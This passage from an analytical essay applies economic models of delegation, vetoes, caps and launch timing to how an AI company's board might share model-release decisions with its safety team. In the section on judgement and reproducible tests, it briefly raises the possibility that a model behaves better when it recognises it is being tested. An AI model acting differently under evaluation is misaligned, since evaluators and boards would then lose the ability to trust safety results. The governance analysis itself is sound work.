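The bias in their model is fixed, but a cautious team's bias may vary. A team that counts harm twice as heavily as the board does will disagree with it more about dangerous models than about harmless ones, and no committee with a fixed leaning can match that. The full board also has to know which way the team and each candidate lean. If it isn't sure whether the team is too cautious or too lenient, it can't tell which directors the team would be frank with. And a board that has to decide on a release next month can't replace its members first, so Harris and Raviv's results apply better to its situation.

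### Adding one technical expert to a lay board

Suppose a lay board that follows a team with a bias of 1 gains one director who can judge the tests. With some probability, her reading is as good as the team's. Otherwise it is noise, and nobody can tell which. Garfagnini and colleagues suggest this way of representing unequal expertise but don't calculate its effects. Doing so for the worked example, with yes-or-no advice from the team, gives these figures:

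| Chance that the expert's reading is informative | Chance of safety at which the team recommends release | Board's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 67% | 0.203 |
| 30% | 64% | 0.194 |
| 50% | 58% | 0.206 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.240 |
| 100% | 45% | 0.329 |

A weak expert can leave the board worse off than no expert. If the team's standard had stayed at 67 per cent, a director whose reading is informative 30 per cent of the time would have raised the board's payoff slightly, to 0.207. But the team expects her to stop some bad releases, so it lowers its standard, which reduces the board's payoff by more than she adds. The board would do better to promise to ignore her, but that would be hard once she had told the other directors that a launch worried her. With a cautious team, whose bias is −0.5, the same director makes no difference, because her reading is never strong enough to change the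 board's mind.

The benefit comes mostly from real expertise, and a board member who meets the team four times a year may not have enough of it. A former laboratory head, for example, may have understood the models of three years ago very well but not understand the current ones. The figures also leave out any effect the member has on how hard the team investigates.

When the options lie on a continuous scale, much depends on whether the expert learns anything that the team doesn't know. Harris and Raviv consider an audit committee whose outside members know only part of what the insiders know about the company's earnings. If what only the insiders know matters more than their bias, the outside members would always let the insiders decide, so who controls the committee has no effect on the accounts.

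The earlier loss formulas show how much an expert on the board would have to know to change the board's choice. With a bias of 0.1, a lay board should delegate and lose 0.010. If the expert can narrow the right release to a stretch half as long as the full scale, the board would still lose 0.015 by keeping the decision, so it should delegate anyway and her knowledge adds nothing. The board should take the decision back only if she can narrow the stretch to less than about 0.35 of the scale.

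An expert director may also change how her colleagues behave. In Harris and Raviv's model, outside directors share what they learn, so each studies less when more people might do the work. Lay directors who used to read the safety report may leave it to the expert. The board would then have one independent opinion instead of several weaker ones, and could not easily tell when the expert was wrong.

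If the expert's knowledge is separate from the team's, Chakraborty and Yılmaz suggest that whom to appoint depends on whether she can share her findings with everyone. If she can, as an outside consultant could with a written report, the company doesn't need anyone who leans toward the team, and directors who share the company's aims should keep the decision. If she can offer only her judgement, the team is likely to tell her more when she is partly sympathetic to its views. On Adams and Ferreira's reasoning, it will also tell her more if she has no say in whether its members keep their jobs.

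## Will a safety team investigate harder if the decision is its own?

So far we have assumed that the safety team already has its test results and the board only has to decide how to use them. In practice, the team has to spend weeks looking for ways a model can go wrong, and the board can't see how hard it looks. If the team looks harder when the decision is its own, delegation has a benefit that the earlier comparisons left out.

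### What the team gains by finding out

Aghion and Tirole built their model around this effort to investigate. The company has several possible release plans, some of them disastrous, and they all look alike until someone investigates. The team learns every plan's outcome with probability *e* and otherwise learns nothing. It chooses *e*, its effort, and bears a personal burden *g*(*e*) that grows faster as *e* increases. The board independently learns the outcomes with probability *E*. If neither learns anything, the company releases nothing and both sides get zero.

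The board's favourite plan is worth *B* to the board, and the team's favourite is worth *αB* to the board on average. The team's favourite is worth *v* to the team, and the board's favourite is worth *βv* to the team. (Aghion and Tirole write *b* for *v*.) They call *α* and *β* congruence parameters, and a value of 1 means no conflict. Leaving out the cost of the board's own study, the payoffs are:

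| Who decides | Board's payoff | Team's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The board | *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* | *Eβv* + (1 − *E*)*ev* − *g*(*e*) |
| The team | *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* | *ev* + (1 − *e*)*Eβv* − *g*(*e*) |

Whether the board or the team decides, it picks its own favourite if it is informed. If the decider is uninformed, a board approves what the team proposes, and a team takes the board's suggestion if the board has one.

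The team increases its effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Under retained authority, that point is where

*g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)*v*,

because the team's findings matter only when the board knows nothing. Under delegation, it is where

*g*′(*e*) = (1 − *βE*)*v*.

Under delegation, the team's findings always determine the release decision. By finding something, the team gives up only the suggestion the board would have made had the team found nothing, which is worth *βv* with probability *E*. The team therefore puts in more effort than it would if the board decided, as long as *β* is below 1 and the board sometimes knows something.

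Take a board that is informed half the time, a team benefit of 0.8, a *β* of 0.6, an effort cost of *e*²/2 and a *B* of 1. These are invented numbers put into the paper's formulas:

| | Board decides | Team decides |
|---|---|---|
| Team's effort | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Board's payoff if *α* = 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Board's payoff if *α* = 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The extra effort is the same in both lower rows, but it outweighs the loss of control only when the team's favourite plan is nearly as good for the board as the board's own. The board should delegate once *α* passes about 0.78.

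If the team's effort had stayed at 0.40, delegation would have given the board 0.66 at an *α* of 0.9, less than the 0.68 it gets by deciding itself. Delegation is therefore better for the board in this example only if it makes the team work harder. Many safety teams are probably limited more by time and computing power than by motivation. A board that delegates to such a team loses control and gets little in return, so it might do better to postpone the launch.

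### A board that knows a little

Delegating doesn't make the team work harder if the board never learns anything on its own. When *E* is zero, both conditions reduce to *g*′(*e*) = *v*. The team expects the board to approve whatever it proposes, so it works as hard as it would with the formal right to decide. In the example, the team's effort is 0.80 and the board gets 0.72 at an *α* of 0.9, whoever decides.

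A board that is informed half the time gets only 0.68 if it keeps the decision, which is less than a board that knows nothing gets. Its knowledge helps it directly but discourages the team from investigating. This comparison makes ignorance look better than it is, because in this model an uninformed board never approves a disaster. Aghion and Tirole make the same point about overloaded managers, who lose control but get more initiative from their staff. A very well-informed board should still decide for itself, since at an *E* of 0.9 it gets 0.91 by deciding and 0.90 by delegating.

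These figures hold the board's knowledge fixed, but directors also choose how much to study. They study less after delegating, since they can use what they learn only if the team finds nothing. If study lowers the board's payoff by *E*², delegation becomes the better choice even at an *α* of 0.6, with a payoff of 0.46 against 0.43. The whole gain comes from the time directors save, since before *E*² is subtracted, delegating reduces the board's payoff from 0.55 to 0.48.

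Delegation can also make the team more willing to help the directors understand a release. If the board keeps the decision, the team gains from a better-informed board only if *β* is greater than *e*. Otherwise it prefers a less-informed board, which leaves it a better chance of getting its own way. In the example, *β* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.40, so the team helps. With a *β* of 0.3, it would work just as hard but not share what it found. A team that owns the decision always gains from a better-informed board, because it can use the board's suggestions when it has none of its own and ignore them otherwise.

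### When delegation makes the team lazier

An agent given authority may not investigate if he already knows of an option that he likes and the principal doesn't, because he can settle for that option. A referee raised this possibility with Aghion and Tirole. Suppose the team in the example has a fallback worth 0.5 to it. Under delegation, investigating gains the team only the difference between 0.8 and 0.5, so its effort falls to 0.30, below the 0.40 it would exert if the board kept authority.

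A safety team that fears blame could fall back on blocking every release, since that needs no testing. Aghion and Tirole reply that the principal (here, the board) can rule out a known bad option in advance. A board could forbid a fallback such as releasing with last year's safeguards, but it can hardly forbid its safety team to block a release.

The team's effort also depends on how the board checks its work. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the board looks for the best plan itself, which makes the team's search less useful. They contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct and closer checking improves behavior. A director who checks whether the team ran the tests it promised should therefore increase its effort, while one who forms her own opinion of the release may reduce it.

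The board's own investigation can even make the team's work worthwhile. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, give the example of Apple's designers, who often said that Steve Jobs's interference motivated them, although he once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box. In their model, the agent comes up with an idea and the principal then investigates it. If she delegates, she has less reason to investigate, and the agent loses a check that might have stopped an idea that was bad for both of them. A safety team that would share the blame for an accident might value a director who spots a legal problem in its plan. If she stops reading the plans after the board delegates, the team may put less effort into them.

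Aghion and Tirole also give an argument for delegation that doesn't depend on effort. Staff value authority, so a company can offer it in place of pay. By that reasoning, the company should delegate decisions that matter a lot to the agent and little to the principal. They note that firms usually centralize decisions that affect the whole company's image or strategy. A major model release is surely one of those decisions.

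### Judgement and reproducible tests

In *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2000; journal version 2002), Stein argues that authority encourages some kinds of investigation and discourages others. His example is a loan officer in Little Rock who spends months learning which local business owners are honest and hardworking. This is soft information, meaning that he can't prove it to anyone. If he runs his own small bank, he can use it to decide whom to lend to. At a large bank, head office may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and cut his budget, which would waste his work. He investigates less because he knows this could happen.

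In Stein's model, two managers each have two projects, and each project is equally likely to be good or bad. Independent managers always have two units of capital each. In a hierarchy, a chief executive sometimes learns that one manager has two good projects and gives him all four units. When her research always succeeds, being informed is worth a quarter less to each manager than if he were independent.

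The result reverses when a manager can prove what he has found. He can then win a larger budget with good evidence, so he investigates more in a hierarchy than he would with a guaranteed sum. With returns that Stein considers reasonable and evidence that is nearly always verifiable, the prospect of winning capital is worth about ten times as much to the manager as investing a fixed sum better. This reversal does not occur in Aghion and Tirole's model.

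A safety team does work that resembles both kinds of lending. A reproducible evaluation has a fixed set of prompts, code and logs, so an outside assessor can rerun it. But an evaluator who has spent three weeks probing a model may suspect that it behaves better when it recognises a test, but be unable to show it. If Stein is right, a team that has to persuade the board will put more work into reproducible evaluations and less into such probing, while a team that decides for itself will follow up its suspicions. In that case, delegation is most useful for new dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

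The reversal may be smaller for a safety team. The managers in Stein's model want more capital, and they can get it by producing hard evidence. A safety team mostly wants the decision it thinks is right, so it probably gains less from producing proof.

Managers in Stein's hierarchy also show good results and keep quiet about bad ones. The chief executive can't be sure that silence means bad news, because a manager who found nothing would be silent too. A cautious safety team would do the opposite, showing the failures and leaving out the clean runs. A board that wants more hard evidence should therefore ask for a list of tests before the team runs them, and for the result of each one.

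Stein expects line managers in a hierarchy to spend too much time on documentation and too little on finding things out. But he counts only the value to the firm. Outside assessors and regulators can also use a documented evaluation, so some documentation that looks wasteful within an AI company may be useful to others.

### Working to win an argument

A team that disagrees with the board may work harder because it has to persuade the board. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision-maker but starts with a different estimate of the facts. He can put effort into finding verifiable evidence, and he can hide what he finds but can't falsify it.

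Suppose that releases lie on an unbounded scale and losses are squared errors. Both sides put the variance of the right release at 1, a successful investigation would halve it, and the board will see the result. To a team that shares the board's opinion, the investigation has a value of 0.5, the reduction in variance. If the team's best guess is instead a release narrower by 1 than the board's, it expects the board to overshoot by 1 without the evidence but by only 0.5 with it, because the evidence would bring their opinions closer together. Persuading the board therefore adds 1² − 0.5² = 0.75 to the value of the investigation, for a total of 1.25.

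If this team had the right to decide, it would have nobody to persuade. It would act on its own guess, and the investigation would again be worth only 0.5. Che and Kartik therefore conclude that the decision-maker has to keep authority to benefit from disagreement, which is the opposite of what Aghion and Tirole predict.

When the board doesn't see the results directly, the team has another reason to investigate. A cautious team will sometimes hide evidence that a model is safe, so the board takes its silence as a sign of safety. The team then needs evidence to show the board to avoid that inference. The board loses the evidence the team hides, but Che and Kartik prove that a small difference of opinion between the board and the team is always better for the board than none.

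They find no such benefit from a small difference in what the two sides want. A team that prefers narrow releases as a matter of taste doesn't expect evidence to persuade the board. But taste and opinion can reinforce each other. In the example, the investigation is worth 1.75 to the team if it also has a cautious bias of 0.5, but only 0.75 if a launch bonus gives it a bias of 0.5 toward release instead. Paying worried people to launch may therefore make them test less, besides its effect on what they recommend.

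Ilinov and colleagues find another benefit of disagreement, one that doesn't depend on persuasion. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the team can learn the truth through effort measured on the same scale. A team that is 90 per cent sure a model is safe would spend at most 0.1 of effort to find out, because it expects to be right nine times in ten anyway. A team that is 60 per cent sure would spend up to 0.4. The board benefits from the team's doubt because the team is willing to investigate more and the board doesn't bear the effort.

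In the full model, the team also chooses what to investigate, and it looks harder for evidence about the outcome it expects. A team with no opinion would therefore learn a lot but make decisions that the board considers slightly wrong. For a yes-or-no release, the model implies that the best team's odds are the square root of the board's. A board that puts the odds that a release is safe at 9 to 1 should want a team that puts them at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If testing is easy enough that a team sharing the board's opinion would decide correctly 95 per cent of the time by the board's reckoning, the 75 per cent team would do so 97 per cent of the time, and a team that was 50 per cent sure would do so 95 per cent of the time.

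The two papers reach different conclusions about a team that is already convinced the AI model is dangerous. In Che and Kartik's analysis, such a team investigates hardest of all, provided the board keeps the decision. In the analysis by Ilinov and colleagues, the team doesn't test, and who formally decides makes no difference because the board follows the team's recommendation. Ilinov and colleagues also suspect that an adviser who wanted to persuade would look for different evidence rather than more evidence. That seems plausible for a safety team, which might search for one alarming failure that directors will remember, even though the board needs to know how often ordinary failures occur.

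### Testing more in order to be heard

A board that can see how much testing the team has done, but not what the tests mean, can ignore the team's advice until the team has tested enough. *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani, 2016) adds costly tests to the uniform cheap-talk example. Each test succeeds with probability *x*, where *x* is the right release, and the board can't verify the team's report of the results.

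Suppose the burden of running each test is equivalent to a loss of 0.001, in the same units as the board's losses. A board that ran the tests itself would stop after 11, and the remaining uncertainty would give it an average loss of 0.0128. A team with full authority and a bias of 0.02 would also stop after 11, but its bias would raise the board's average loss to 0.0132.

Now the board keeps the decision and ignores any team that hasn't run exactly 23 tests. The team would rather pay for 23 tests than have no influence, so it runs them. It also reports the results honestly, because with so few tests even the smallest possible lie would move the board's decision by 0.04, and the team wants to move it by only 0.02. The board's loss falls to 0.0067, about half its loss under delegation, and the team bears the cost of the tests.

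Advice therefore beats delegation when the bias is small, which reverses Dessein's ranking in the range where delegation looked strongest when the team got its information without effort. At a bias of 0.1, delegation is better again, since it gives the board a loss of 0.023 and advice can't bring the loss much below 0.030.

Argenziano and colleagues point to American courts to argue that a board could realistically ignore a report based on 20 careful tests. Judges there usually exclude an expert's testimony altogether if they find that it lacks sufficient facts or data. The paper also shows that the threat to ignore the report isn't essential. If the team's bias is small enough, every efficient equilibrium gives more precise decisions than the board's own testing would, except the one the team likes best, which gives equally precise decisions. If the board can't see how many tests the team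 ran, the team may still over-invest, but under narrower conditions.

An AI company could copy the courts by keeping a launch off the board's agenda until the team has finished an agreed programme of tests. But a team can pad a count of tests with easy ones. This problem doesn't arise in the model, where every test is equally informative.

### What happened when banks gave loan officers authority

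Banks provide some of the best evidence on whether authority changes effort, because they record both what a loan officer thought of a borrower and whether the borrower repaid. Malenko describes two studies of banks that changed who decides on loans.

Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015) studied a reform in Chinese banks that moved lending decisions from committees to individual loan officers. The officers' performance probably didn't cause the reform, so comparing loans before and after it is informative. After the reform, the banks gave more weight to the officers' internal ratings of borrowers, and the ratings predicted loan outcomes better. Liberti (2018) studied a similar reorganisation at a large bank in Argentina. He used surveys of borrowers to measure effort and concluded that officers with more authority worked harder to gather information.

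Both results fit Aghion and Tirole's theory and Stein's account of soft information, but the Chinese result has other possible explanations. An officer who has to convince a committee may shade his rating, so the rating would become more accurate once he no longer had to convince anyone, even if he worked no harder. Another possible explanation is that replacing a committee with one named person makes it clearer whom to blame for a bad loan. Liberti's survey evidence is stronger against the first explanation than the second.

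Qian and colleagues also found that when a branch head and a loan officer had worked together longer, the officer's ratings were more accurate and the bank relied on them more. Malenko reads this as a sign that officers work harder when their information reaches their superiors intact. If so, a board that is known to listen to its safety team may get some of the benefit of delegation without delegating.

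Loan officers resemble safety evaluators. Both gather soft information for superiors who can't check it, both may have reasons to favour approval, and nobody finds out whether a loan or release they refused would have gone well. But a loan officer makes many similar decisions, and most bad loans become apparent when the borrower stops paying. A bank can therefore tell within a few years whether an officer's judgement is good, and the officer knows this. A safety team judges a handful of major releases, each unlike the last, and some harms may never be traceable to the model. The bank also bears most of the loss from a bad loan, and can't lose more than it lent.

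The bank studies are some evidence that a safety team would investigate harder if it made the decision, but they are little help in estimating how much harder. Many safety researchers chose the work because they worry about the dangers, so they may already be trying about as hard as they can.

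## Can a board hand over only part of the decision?

Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, point out that many firms let division managers approve investments up to a certain size but leave larger ones to their superiors. A board could divide release decisions the same way, letting the safety team approve access for a few vetted customers and deciding on any wider access itself.

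### A cap on what the team may approve

Bengt Holmström observed that letting an agent choose from a list amounts to asking him for information and promising to act on it in a particular way. The board then has to find the best list. According to Alonso and Matouschek, Holmström proved that a best list exists but didn't work out what it looks like. They later did so in *Optimal delegation*, and found that the list should be an unbroken range when the two sides' aims are close enough.

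On the scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (full access), that means a cap for a team that leans toward release. Suppose the board sets the cap at *c*. The team wants *x* + *b*, so it chooses that whenever the cap allows it and chooses *c* otherwise. It hits the cap for every *x* between *c* − *b* and 1. If the board had to pick one release for all those values, it would pick their midpoint, so the best cap equals that midpoint:

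*c* = (*c* − *b* + 1)/2, which gives *c* = 1 − *b*.

When *x* is below 1 − 2*b*, the team overshoots by *b*, as it would under full delegation. When *x* is higher, the release is always 1 − *b*, and the error lies somewhere between −*b* and *b*, with an average square of *b*²/3. The board's average loss is therefore

(1 − 2*b*)*b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

| Bias *b* | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with advice | Loss with full delegation |
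|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.160 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

At a bias of 0.3, the board should delegate with a cap, which works much better than either deciding alone or handing over the whole decision. Full delegation stops being worthwhile at a bias of about 0.29 (or 0.33 if 1 is a hard limit), but delegation with a cap is better than an uninformed decision up to 0.5. At a bias of 0.1, the cap makes little difference.

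On the earlier scale, vetted access was 0.2 and general access behind strict filters was 0.6. A team with a bias *b* of 0.3 could approve either on its own, and a release with weaker filters would go to the board. But if the team asks for more than 0.7, the board learns only that the right release is between 0.4 and 1. Its best guess is 0.7, so it should approve a release at 0.7 and nothing wider. The team can't usefully add detail, because its advice can narrow a range only if the range is wider than 4*b*, and this one is 2*b* wide. So sending wide releases to the board helps only if the board can learn something the team doesn't tell it, perhaps from outside assessors.

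The board doesn't need to know the bias exactly. If it sets the cap at 0.8 for a team whose bias is really 0.3, it loses 0.057 instead of 0.054. If the bias is really 0.1, the same cap gives a loss of 0.010, no better than having no cap.

A board could also forbid releases in the middle of the scale, but *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) explains why this hurts both sides. Suppose the team has a bias of 0.1 and the board forbids every release between 0.4 and 0.6. A team that wanted 0.45 now picks 0.4, and one that wanted 0.55 picks 0.6. The average release stays the same, but the errors vary more, and the board's loss on the affected models rises from 0.010 to 0.013. A company that has prepared only two or three release packages takes a similar loss, even if it never meant to rule out the options in between.

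### Caps when a wide release costs more

The possibility of a cap was a reason to doubt the earlier conclusion that a board should keep dangerous decisions from a team that leans toward release. The same method gives the best cap when losses are unequal. If the loss from going too far is nine times the loss from falling short by the same distance, the best cap is 1 − 3*b*, where *b* is the team's bias. For a bias of 0.1, the cap is 0.7 and the board loses 0.066, compared with 0.087 with advice and 0.090 with full delegation. For a bias of 0.2, the cap drops to 0.4, a little more than vetted access, and the board loses 0.168, compared with 0.188 with advice and 0.360 with full delegation.

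When the bias is 0.25 or more, the best cap is 0.25, which an uninformed board would choose anyway. When overshooting is 400 times as bad, a cap stops being useful at a bias of just under 0.05. The earlier conclusion therefore holds for catastrophic risks, but when the risks are serious without being catastrophic, the board can let the safety team decide within the narrow end of the scale.

The matching limit for a cautious team would be a floor, a minimum release that the team has to exceed for every model. With the nine-to-one losses and a bias of −0.2, the best floor is 0.07, which lowers the board's loss only from 0.035 to 0.033. A board with a cautious team can leave out the floor, because the gain is small and the team would have to release models that it believes nobody should have.

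### Limiting the board's choices instead

A board can also keep the decision but limit its own options in advance. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) studied a principal who commits to a short list of options, hears advice, and then chooses from the list. They found that the list improves the advice and can leave the principal better off than delegating would.

At a bias of 0.3, a board that is free to choose any release learns nothing from the team and has an average loss of 0.083. Suppose it prepares only two packages, at 0.34 and 0.66. The team prefers the narrower one when *x* is below 0.2 and the wider one otherwise, and it has no reason to lie about which it prefers. A board that hears "narrower" would like to release at 0.1, but the closest package it has is 0.34. Its average loss is 0.058, much lower than 0.083 and almost as low as with the best cap. Both packages are wider than the board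 would want after hearing the advice, and that concession makes the team willing to answer truthfully. The arrangement works only if the board can't quickly put together a third package.

Some releases involve two linked choices, and the board could hand over one of them. Alonso (2009), in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, found that if each choice is worth more when the other is larger, giving an agent (here, the safety team) control of one makes the agent's advice about the other more informative. If each choice partly replaces the other, sharing control makes the advice worse.

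The number of users and the size of the monitoring staff are probably complements, since monitoring is more valuable when there are more users. Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards may be substitutes, since more of one leaves fewer problems for the other to find. In Alonso's model, however, sharing control is worthwhile only when the agent wants more of both things than the principal does, so the result is of little use to a board with a cautious team.

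### A board's veto over the team

A board could delegate the decision but keep a veto over the safety team's proposals. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. In Mylovanov's restatement of this condition for the uniform example, full delegation is better as long as the bias is at most a third of the distance from the default (what happens after a veto) to the top of the scale. If a veto means no release, the limit on the bias is 1/3.

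The damage comes from the requests that the team can no longer make. With a bias of 0.2, the board would infer from an honest request for 0.3 that the right release is 0.1. It would refuse, because releasing nothing is off by only 0.1, while releasing 0.3 is off by 0.2. It would refuse every honest request below 0.4 for the same reason.

The team therefore changes what it asks for. In one equilibrium, it asks for 0.2 if *x* is below 0.2, for 0.6 if *x* is between 0.2 and 0.4, and for what it really wants if *x* is higher. The board accepts every one of these requests, but it loses 0.045 on average, compared with 0.040 under full delegation. An outsider would see a veto that nobody had ever used and might conclude that it had no effect, when in fact it had eliminated every release between 0.2 and 0.6. (The game has several equilibria, and these figures come from solving one of them for the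 uniform example.)

Mylovanov shows that a veto can do as well as the best cap if the board also chooses the default. For a team that leans toward release, the right default is 1 − *b*. With a bias of 0.2, the team proposes what it wants up to 0.8, and the board accepts because each proposal is closer to the board's ideal than 0.8 is. If the team proposes more, the board vetoes it and the release goes ahead at 0.8. The board doesn't have to promise to approve proposals up to 0.8, since approving them is in its interest.

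However, a veto that triggers a fairly wide release is no use to a board that wants to stop a dangerous model. For AI releases, Mylovanov's theorem is useful mainly because it draws attention to what happens after a veto. If vetted customers already have the model and the team proposes wider access, a veto leaves access at 0.2. The limit in Dessein's result then falls from 0.33 to 0.27, so a veto becomes worth having at a somewhat smaller bias.

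Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disputes Dessein's ranking more directly. In his model, a veto beats delegation however far apart the two sides' aims are, if poor proposals are common enough and the veto makes the agent drop those he would otherwise have carried out. A veto can deter a team only if the team expects the board to refuse weak plans. That expectation seems realistic when the weakness is visible, such as a missing test, but less so when it lies in how the team interpreted its results.

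The disagreement is partly about what kind of decision the board faces. A team that can choose any point on a scale will distort its requests if the board can veto them. When the launch plan is fixed, the team has nothing to adjust, so keeping a veto leaves the board no worse off than delegating fully. A board with its own evidence does better still by hearing the team's advice.

### A team's veto over the executives

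Dessein, Marino and Mylovanov all study an informed agent who proposes and a less informed principal who can refuse. None of their models covers a safety team's veto over launches that product executives propose, where the side that can refuse is better informed.

If the executives always propose the same launch plan, a safety team with a veto makes the whole decision. The earlier results for delegating a yes-or-no release decision then apply unchanged.

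The veto is much weaker if the executives can choose the plan. Suppose they want the widest release they can get and know what the team will tolerate, and the team has no bias. If the right release is 0.3, the team will accept anything up to 0.6, because 0.6 is as far from 0.3 as no release is. The executives therefore propose 0.6. In general, they can get twice the right release, up to full access. On the uniform scale, the board loses 0.083 on average, exactly what it would lose by choosing 0.5 without any information, so the veto adds nothing even though the team is honest and well informed.

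A cautious team does far better in this position. With a bias of −0.2, it wants only 0.1 when the right release is 0.3, so it will accept at most 0.2. The board's average loss falls to 0.023. The best bias for a team that can only say no is −0.25, which gives a loss of 0.021. These figures are calculated from the uniform example and exaggerate the executives' power, since real executives are unsure what the team will accept and may ask for less to avoid a refusal. They still suggest that a board should look for a more cautious head of safety for a post that carries only a veto than for one that carries the right to choose the release.

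The board could also let the team name the conditions under which it would approve a release. For example, if the executives propose general access, the team could approve access for vetted customers only. This gives the team some choice over the terms of the release, and the executives lose much of the advantage of making the first proposal.

### Putting someone in between

A board can also hand over part of the decision by giving it to an intermediary whose aims lie between the board's and the team's, an option Dessein identified. The team tells the intermediary more than it would tell the board, because the intermediary's aims are closer to its own, and the intermediary's decisions are less biased than the team's would be.

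Suppose the team has a bias of 0.3 and the intermediary has a bias of 0.15. The board would learn nothing from the team, but the intermediary can learn which of two ranges *x* lies in. By the earlier formulas, her loss is 0.043 by her own standard. Her bias adds 0.15² to the board's loss, bringing it to 0.066, compared with 0.083 if the board decides alone and 0.090 if it delegates to the team. At a team bias of 0.2, the best intermediary reduces the board's loss by less than 0.002 compared with full delegation, so looking for one is hardly worth the effort.

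A specialist committee of directors could fill this role. It resembles the sympathetic committee in Chakraborty and Yılmaz's model, but that committee has its own information, whereas Dessein's intermediary knows only what the team tells her. If the directors understand law or markets, the case for giving them the decision is stronger than the loss of 0.066 indicates. If they bring only moderate opinions, a cap is better because its loss is 0.054 and the board doesn't have to find someone whose bias is exactly half the team's.

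An intermediary can also help by knowing the people involved. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who doesn't know how biased a junior official is, and a senior official who does. The minister may do best to give up control of the junior and hand full authority to the senior. Directors who see the safety team four times a year are in a similar position to the minister. A chief scientist who has worked with the team for years may know which of its warnings to take literally. However, Dessein's argument applies only if her preferences lie between those of the board and the team. It doesn't apply to an executive who wants launches more than either of them, even if he ranks between them on the organisation chart.

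### Who should choose the date

Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016) show in *Timing Decisions in Organizations* why the direction of the team's bias matters more than its size when the board chooses a launch date, which it can postpone but not move into the past.

In their simplest example, with the dates converted to months, the right launch date is equally likely to be any time between 2 and 10 months from now. Only the team knows the date. The board's loss is the square of the error in months. The two sides can talk as often as they like, and the board decides.

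First, suppose a cautious team wants to launch a month after the board's ideal date. The team says "wait" until its own preferred date and then says "launch". The board then learns that its ideal date was a month ago. It can't go back, and waiting longer would only make the launch later, so it launches at once. The team gets exactly the date it wants by being honest, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

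If the board launched earlier, without waiting for the team, it would be guessing at the right date. In the first few months the range of possible dates is wide, so a launch that is reliably one month late is better than a guess. The range shrinks with every month that the team says "wait". By month 9, the right date must be between months 8 and 10, so the board's best guess is 9 and it launches then whatever the team says. This serves the board as well as the best rule it could have committed to in advance, so delegation can't improve on it.

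Now take a team that wants to launch a month early. If it says "launch" a month before the right date, the board can work this out, and this time it can wait the extra month. The team expects this and says "launch" even earlier, so exact reports break down as they did on the release scale. The cautious team's advice stays reliable because the board can't undo a delay, but the board can always add a delay after a hasty team says "launch". Grenadier and colleagues prove that repeated conversations with a hasty team are no better than a single report at the start.

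The table gives the board's average loss in this example. The last two columns are a new calculation in which launching too early causes nine times as much loss as launching too late. The team weighs errors around its own ideal date the same way.

| Arrangement | Cautious team, equal losses | Hasty team, equal losses | Cautious team, early launch costs more | Hasty team, early launch costs more |
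|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board decides after one report | 2.3 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Board decides, team reports at any time | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Team decides | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Team decides, within a limit on dates | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 6.0 |

When losses are equal, the board should keep the decision if its team is cautious and would do better to hand it over if the team is hasty. Most directors would probably do the opposite. A cautious team already gets its way through advice, so giving it authority adds nothing. But the board loses most of a hasty team's knowledge unless the team can act on it. As with decisions about scale, full delegation to a hasty team is worthwhile only if the team's bias is small enough.

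The advice about cautious teams still holds when an early launch would do much more harm, but the board waits longer before acting without a recommendation, until about 9.7 months instead of 9. The advice about hasty teams is less robust. When an early launch does nine times as much harm, full delegation gives a loss of 9.0, and the board does better by deciding from a single report. This is true only if the team shares the board's greater fear of an early launch. If the team thinks early and late errors are equally bad, its report gives the board no information, deciding alone gives a loss of 12, and full delegation is again better.

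With a hasty team, limiting the dates it can choose gives the lowest loss either way. The board launches nothing before a fixed month and lets the team decide from then on. The best month to hand over is month 3 when the losses are equal and month 5 when the loss from an early launch is nine times as large. In practice, this would be a minimum testing period that the team can't shorten. If the loss from an early launch is 49 times as large or more, the best handover comes so late that the team has nothing left to decide, and the board should choose the date itself.

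The month 9 deadline exists only because the example assumes that the right date comes by month 10. Such a deadline would be alarming for a system that might never be safe, but in the full model the right date can be indefinitely far away. The board then never launches without a moderately cautious team's recommendation, so the team has complete real authority while the board keeps the formal right to decide.

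Grenadier and colleagues add two results that favor the board keeping the decision when its team is cautious. If the board might learn the right date from another source, the team recommends launching sooner, because holding out is less likely to get it the date it wants. And when the board is in a hurry but the team has no bias, the launch can happen at the unbiased date even though the board decides, because by the time the team recommends launching, the board thinks it is already late. This would reassure outsiders who worry about an impatient board, provided the board isn't so impatient that it stops waiting for advice. Malenko predicts from the same reasoning that, in centralised firms, what the agent knows should explain more of the timing when he prefers delay, as with closing a bank branch, than when he prefers haste, as with launching a product.

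### Who decides when testing stops

In those timing models, the team knows the right date from the start. A real company finds out by testing, and somebody has to decide when it has tested enough. Henry and Ottaviani separate the decision to stop testing from the final approval. In their model, a researcher pays for the tests and gains the same amount from approval whether or not the product is good. An evaluator sees every result and gains only if the product is good. The researcher resembles a product group that runs its own tests more than a safety team that shares the loss from a bad release. The evaluator could be the board or the safety team.

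They compare three arrangements:

- The researcher decides when to stop testing and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request for approval.
- The evaluator can respond to any request by asking for more tests, and promises nothing.
- The evaluator announces a standard in advance and approves anything that meets it.

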